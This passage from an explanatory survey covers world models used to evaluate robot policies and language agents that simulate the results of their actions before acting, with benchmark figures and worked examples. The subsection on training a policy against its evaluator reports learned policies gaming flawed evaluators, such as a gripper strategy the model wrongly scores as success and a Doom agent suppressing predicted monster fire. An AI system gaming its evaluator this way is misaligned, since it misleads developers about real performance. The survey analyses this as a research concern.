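| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Failures shown as successes, out of 144 | 26 | 12 |
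| Successes shown as failures, out of 96 | 13 | 11 |

The errors in success rates are averages over 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, with ten episodes each. DreamTrue's average error is less than one episode in ten. Its overall predicted success rate was 0.4 percentage points too high, compared with 5.4 for Ctrl-World, because its two types of mistake almost cancel out.

DreamTrue had also learned from other recordings made in the same simulator, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra training contributed. Because the models replayed actions the policies had already chosen, the test didn't cover the feedback loop in the Veo study, where one bad frame can change what the policy does next.

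Li and colleagues also mention PlayWorld (2026), a model trained on data that robots collect by interacting with objects on their own. Such data probably contain many failed attempts that demonstrations leave out.

### Cheaper video and automated judges

An evaluator's ranking can also depend on how much computation it uses. Many video models start from random noise and remove it in a series of *sampling steps*. Fewer steps take less computation but can make the frames less accurate. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) tested three policies inside five video models on 17 tasks for which real success rates were available.

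Three of the models used image encodings designed only to reproduce the image. With ten sampling steps, their correlations with the real success rates were between 0.49 and 0.57. With two steps, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.21, and these models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. The other two models used encodings that were also trained to capture how a scene changes over time. With two steps, they still ranked OpenVLA above Octo, and their correlations were 0.51 and 0.67.

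Within each policy, the first three models' correlations across tasks changed by at most 0.14, so these models were still about as useful for comparing tasks, although they could no longer be used to compare policies. A possible reason is that poor images affect OpenVLA more than Octo. Scardecchia and Yang tested only one training run of each model, so the exact figures may vary, but the result shows that a ranking checked at one setting may not hold at a setting that uses less compute.

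Automated judges add their own errors. Quevedo and colleagues used GPT-4o, which recognised 95% of successes in simulated videos and 81% in real ones, and rarely mistook a failure for a success. Scardecchia and Yang used Claude Opus 5.5 and checked it against human labels on 48 recordings of real robots. It recognised all 24 successes but judged 6 of the 24 failures to be successes.

If a judge accepts a quarter of failures as successes, a policy with a true success rate of 0.8 scores 0.85, and one with a rate of 0.2 scores 0.4. The ranking stays correct because the judge accepts the same share of both policies' failures. But one policy might succeed 50% of the time and fail in obvious ways, so the judge accepts only 5% of its failures. Another might succeed 40% of the time but often leave the object just beside its target, so the judge accepts 25% of its failures. The worse policy then ranks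 first, with a score of 0.55 against 0.525.

### Training a policy against its evaluator

A developer with a good evaluator may also want to use its scores to train the policy. The rankings in the Veo study don't show whether this would work, because those policies learned from human demonstrations and none had practised in the video model they were tested in. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that an evaluator that works on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

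For example, a policy might lift a real cup in 60% of attempts, and the video model might predict this correctly. But if the gripper closes just beside the cup, the real cup never moves, while the model shows it rising 90% of the time. Training on predicted success would therefore favour closing the gripper beside the cup. The evaluator could still have ranked all earlier policies perfectly if none of them had closed the gripper there. The Doom agent failed in much the same way when it learned movements that stopped the predicted monsters from firing.

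Training against a learned evaluator can still produce real improvements. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tested policies trained inside seven video models on two simulated tasks, with three ways of calculating the reward. In every combination, the policies succeeded more often in the actual simulator than before this training, though less often than policies trained in the simulator itself. DreamTrue's developers also trained their video model against a learned judge. People who weren't told which model had made each video found implausible interactions in 6% of its videos of altered actions, down from 48%, so the improvement was not limited to the judge's scores.

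A policy can improve while its predicted score rises much faster than its real one. Predicted scores may then rank two trained policies in the wrong order, even if both are better than the original. Detecting this requires testing the same trained policies both in the model and in reality. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies in a world model, then tests them in WorldGym and on real robot arms. Checking the policies in a second video model would avoid robot trials, but if both models learned mainly from successful demonstrations, they may share the same bias towards predicting success.

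## Language agents that predict the results of their actions

The video models in the previous section predict what a camera would show. A language model can instead predict the result of an action in words, such as "the search results now appear in order of price". A *language agent* is a program that uses a language model to choose its actions, and some language agents make such predictions before they act.

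### One model in two roles

Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text. If the text describes a situation and an action, a likely continuation describes the result, and if it describes a situation and a goal, a likely continuation is an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a single model can therefore learn to be both a world model and a policy from the same training objective.

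In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), Hao, Gu and colleagues used one language model both to rate actions and to predict their results. They tested their method, RAP, on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which an agent moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. The state is a list of facts in words, such as "the orange block is on the table". One prompt has the model rate the legal moves, and another has it predict which facts a move would change.

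RAP gives each move two scores. One is the logarithm of the probability the language model assigns to the move, and the other grows with the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets. A tree search similar to MuZero's then looks for the sequence of moves with the best total.

Suppose a red, a yellow and an orange block are on a table, and the goal is to have the red block on the yellow one and the orange block on the red one. Picking up a block and stacking it are separate actions.

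| Plan | Goal conditions met after 2 actions | Actions needed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Stack red on yellow first | 1 of 2 | 4 |
| Stack orange on red first | 1 of 2 | 8 |

After two actions, both plans look equally good. But the agent can't move red while orange is on top of it, so under the second plan it has to take the stack apart and start again. An agent that tracks the predicted state can discover this before it moves a block.

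Using LLaMA-33B, a model from 2023, RAP solved 64% of 201 puzzles that need up to six actions. It solved every two-action puzzle but only 42% of those that needed the most actions. When the same model wrote out a plan directly, it solved 17% of the two-action puzzles and none of the longest. Sampling ten direct plans and counting a puzzle as solved if any of them worked raised the two-action figure only to 23%, so extra attempts don't explain the difference. But some of RAP's gain may come from the list of legal moves it received at every step, since the direct planner had to work out which moves were legal.

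For other tasks, RAP prompts the model with the question of whether a reasoning step is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. It can also sample several predictions and use the share that agree as the score. Both scores come from the model that made the prediction, so an error the model makes consistently can still score well.

### Two clicks and the page that appears

Blocksworld has fixed rules, but every website works differently, and some clicks can't be undone. An agent that tries every button in an online shop may place an order. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces WebDreamer, an agent that predicts what each click would do before choosing one.

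At each step, WebDreamer proposes several actions and drops those that seem irrelevant. A language model then describes how the page would change after each remaining action. GPT-4o reads each description and rates the task as complete (1), on track (0.5) or off track (0). WebDreamer averages several ratings per action, carries out the action with the highest average, and plans again from the new page.

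In an invented example, a user wants the cheapest external hard drive in an online shop, and the agent considers two links.

| Click | Predicted page | Four ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Office Products" | Paper, pens and printers | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Electronics" | Phones, cameras and a link to hard drives | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent clicks "Electronics". The page does show phones and cameras, but it has no link to hard drives, because this shop lists them under "Office Products". The prediction, though reasonable for a typical shop, was wrong here. The scorer could not detect the error because it had only the predicted description of the page, which had not yet been opened.

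Here the mistake wastes one click, and the agent can go back. If the model had instead predicted that a "Continue" button would show an order summary, but the button placed the order, the agent would have replanned too late to prevent the purchase.

Planning again also doesn't correct the model. Chu and colleagues distinguish systems that only simulate from those that revise their model when its predictions fail. WebDreamer doesn't retrain its model after a wrong prediction, so it could make the same mistake in the next shop with this layout.

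### How much the predictions helped

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that chose actions without simulating them. The table gives success rates in percent. VisualWebArena uses copies of websites that researchers can reset, while the other two benchmarks use real websites.

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
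| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicts | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, small untrained model predicts | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, same small model after training | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Search by trying actions on the site | 26.2 | none | none |

The agent did better on all three benchmarks with GPT-4o's predictions, although it completed only five more of the 104 tasks on Mind2Web-Live. Searching by trying actions on the site itself worked slightly better on VisualWebArena, but it requires resetting the site, which isn't possible on the real web. This search was also slower, taking 12.5 minutes per task on the classified-ads site, compared with about three for WebDreamer and just over one without simulation.

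To test whether the gain came from predicting results or only from comparing several actions, the team removed the predictions on the shopping tasks and had GPT-4o score the proposed actions directly. This helped a little, but the agent still did much worse than the full WebDreamer.

WebDreamer's advantage shrank when it predicted two or three steps ahead instead of one. Prediction errors compounded, and the language model also tended to propose clicking on helpful items that weren't on the predicted page. In the hard-drive example, it might follow a click on "Office Products" with a click on a "Hard Drives" link that it had made up. Every first action then seems to lead to the goal, so the scores no longer separate good actions from bad ones.

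The small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, was of little use as a world model until the team trained it. A program took random actions on over a million web pages, and a larger model described how each action changed the screenshot. After training on 3.1 million such descriptions, the small model was almost as useful to the agent as GPT-4o. A further 25,000 examples from each of the three VisualWebArena sites helped on the shopping and classified-ads sites but not on the copy of Reddit, whose pages contain long passages of text.

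The team chose among training versions by measuring how often the predictions led the scorer to rate a correct action at least as high as the wrong ones. Across the models they tested, a version of this measure correlated with success on Mind2Web-Live at 0.85. Unlike average prediction error, this measure directly tests whether the predictions support the right choice.

### Agents that decide when to simulate

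WebDreamer's program simulates the candidate actions at every step. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent choose at each turn whether to act or to try an action in a simulator first.

The study, published at the language-processing conference ACL, tested nine vision-language models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Four tasks required actions: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, moving through a 3D scene and directing a robot arm. In these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct and any failure came from how the model used them. In four other tasks, the models answered questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator.

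The table shows average results on the action tasks for five of the models.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator available | Episodes in which it simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | almost 100% |

Of the nine models, only the two GPT-5 models did better on average with the simulator, while six did worse and one stayed the same. The study's abstract reports a decline of up to 5%, but its detailed results include a drop of 8 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick. Success fell further when the instructions required agents to simulate before acting.

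On the image questions, five of the nine models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never used it. Accuracy barely changed for any model. GPT-5's scores changed by a percentage point on each test even though it ran no simulations, so changes of that size in other models may also be due to chance.

Qian and colleagues found that agents misused the predictions in about 15% of cases. They conclude that the main problem is deciding when to simulate, how to interpret the result and how to act on it. On the action tasks, agents often kept revising their plans without making progress. On the image questions, they sent the simulator vague requests, received ambiguous pictures and became more confused. Agents also tended to simulate only their first guess. If that guess is wrong, a plausible simulation can make the agent more confident in it, whereas simulating several alternatives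 might reveal a better one.

This diagnosis relies partly on GPT-4o, which helped label the reasons for success and failure. The study also found that agents succeeded less often when they simulated more, but this may be partly because harder tasks prompt more simulation. As the paper describes the procedure, each simulation also uses one of a limited number of turns, so an agent that simulates each move first can make only half as many real moves. This could explain some of the decline even if the agent interprets every result correctly.

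The newest model in the study was GPT-5, and the GPT-5 models' gains suggest that the pattern may not hold for later models. The study did not include Claude or Gemini models.

### When a prediction becomes a false memory

A language agent's *context* is the text that the model reads before each decision. It usually includes what the model wrote at earlier steps, so a wrong prediction can affect later decisions. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to open a door and predicts that the door is now open, though it is still closed. If the agent doesn't check, it plans to walk into the next room. When that fails, it may look for some other obstacle because its context still describes the door as open.

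Song and Cai measured such errors on planning tasks made up of linked jobs, each with a status such as "pending" or "completed". Their *hallucinated-state rate* is the share of predicted statuses that are wrong. They also recorded how often agents chose impossible actions and how often they finished the task.

If each step has a 10% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error in ten steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This assumes that errors are independent. If one error makes the next more likely, then at the same average error rate, fewer attempts contain an error, but those that do contain more.

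To catch false claims early, Song and Cai's hybrid planner adds a small neural network that learned from the true results of actions. The language model chooses an action and predicts its result, and the program compares this prediction with the network's:

agreement = number of jobs that both expect to change / number of jobs that either expects to change

Suppose the language model predicts that running job 3 will complete jobs 3 and 7, while the network predicts that only job 3 will change. The agreement is 1/2. Job 7 also depends on job 4, which is still pending, so the language model is wrong. When agreement is low, the program describes the disagreement to the language model and prompts it to reconsider before it acts. The check can't catch an error that both predictors make. It also compares only which jobs change, so it would miss a disagreement about whether a job will succeed or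 fail.

With GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, the hybrid planner reduced the hallucinated-state rate from 17.6% to 3.5% across four sets of tasks and used about 20% more text. But the language model alone had already completed every task, so the hybrid planner could not improve the completion rate. Both planners received the true status of every job at each step, which probably kept most false claims from carrying over into later steps.

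On a different task, which involved following links through a database of facts, the hybrid planner raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 83.3% to 87.2%. Its hallucinated-state rate was still 79.7%, so evidently many of the false claims did little harm.

In the paper's main comparison, the hybrid planner raised the success rate from 66.8% to 83.8%, but the tests used a program that imitates a language model's choices and errors. Song and Cai set the program's error rates using only five real runs of GPT-4o-mini, so the result depends heavily on how representative those runs were. In the same simulated tests, a network that predicted 70% of transitions correctly helped the planner about as much as one that predicted more than 99% correctly, which further suggests that accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a predictive model is.

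### Taxi routes and detours

A model can also predict each next step well without keeping track of where it is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa and others, 2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. The models learned to continue a route to its destination. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions looked little like the real one, and the models could no longer plan routes reliably when the researchers introduced detours.

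Suppose a taxi can turn north or east at both junction A and junction B. A model that confuses the two junctions still predicts a legal next turn at both. But the taxi can turn left one block north of A, while a left turn one block north of B leads into a wall. The mistake appears only when a test compares longer continuations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the taxi task because accurate next-step predictions can hide broken routes.

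A model can rely on familiar sequences of turns on common routes even if its map is wrong. A detour takes it off those routes, so it has to identify which junction it has reached, as any agent does when it replans.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reran a severe version of the detour test. On about three-quarters of moves, the test replaced the model's choice with the least likely legal turn that still left the destination within reach. Across 10,000 rides, the model stopped at the destination in 63.6%, made an illegal move in 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place in the rest. A single forced turn did not immediately disrupt the model's internal record of its position, but repeated forced turns led to unlikely routes, where that record weakened. The model had therefore learned something about the streets, but not enough to keep track of its position on unfamiliar routes.

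In the 2025 follow-up, which used planetary orbits, Vafa and colleagues tested how a trained model extrapolates from a small amount of new data. Models whose extrapolations fitted the true structure of a problem were also better at learning new tasks based on that structure. These experiments used transformers trained only on routes, orbits or similar sequences, so they don't show how coherent the world models of large general-purpose language models are.

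### Where trained simulators helped

*From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict the next state in text-based environments. Agents that used these models as simulators made safer decisions and learned more efficiently from the simulated experience. The benefits depended on how complex the environment was and on whether the training data covered the agents' behaviour and resembled the situations encountered later.

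*ICPRL* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model for physics puzzles. Given an image and a proposed action, the model predicts the probability of success and gives a short description of what will happen. Its training data deliberately included solutions and failed actions, while the training data for the robot video models often lacked failed actions. A search program uses the predicted probabilities to choose among actions that a separate policy proposes.

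The method can also average the predicted probability of success over slightly altered versions of an action. If one shot at a ball has a predicted success rate of 0.9 but similar shots average 0.2, the 0.9 may be a model error, or the shot may require impossible precision. A shot with a predicted rate of 0.7 is a safer choice if similar shots also average 0.7.

The full system solved 93.3% of the puzzles in I-PHYRE, a multi-step task. On a pool game that it had not trained on, it succeeded 71.0% of the time, more than twice the rate of OpenAI's o3. The policy had also practised on physics tasks, so these figures don't measure the world model's contribution alone.

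The methods in this section differ in who makes the final comparison as well as in how well they predict.

| Method | Source of predictions | What chooses the action | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP, 2023 | Untrained language model | Search program | Large gain on Blocksworld |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o | Untrained language model | Highest score | Gain of 5 to 11 points |
| WebDreamer, small model | Trained on 3.1 million web actions | Highest score | Gain of 4 to 9 points |
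| Qian and colleagues, nine models up to GPT-5 | Exact copy of the environment | The agent itself | From 8 points lower to 2 higher |

The agents with perfect predictions gained the least. In the other three rows, a program always simulated several options and compared their scores, so the language model never had to decide when to simulate or when to stop. This fits Qian and colleagues' diagnosis, but the tasks and models also differed. A direct test would run the same agent twice with an exact simulator, once letting the agent decide when to use it and once having a program simulate every candidate action and pick the best.
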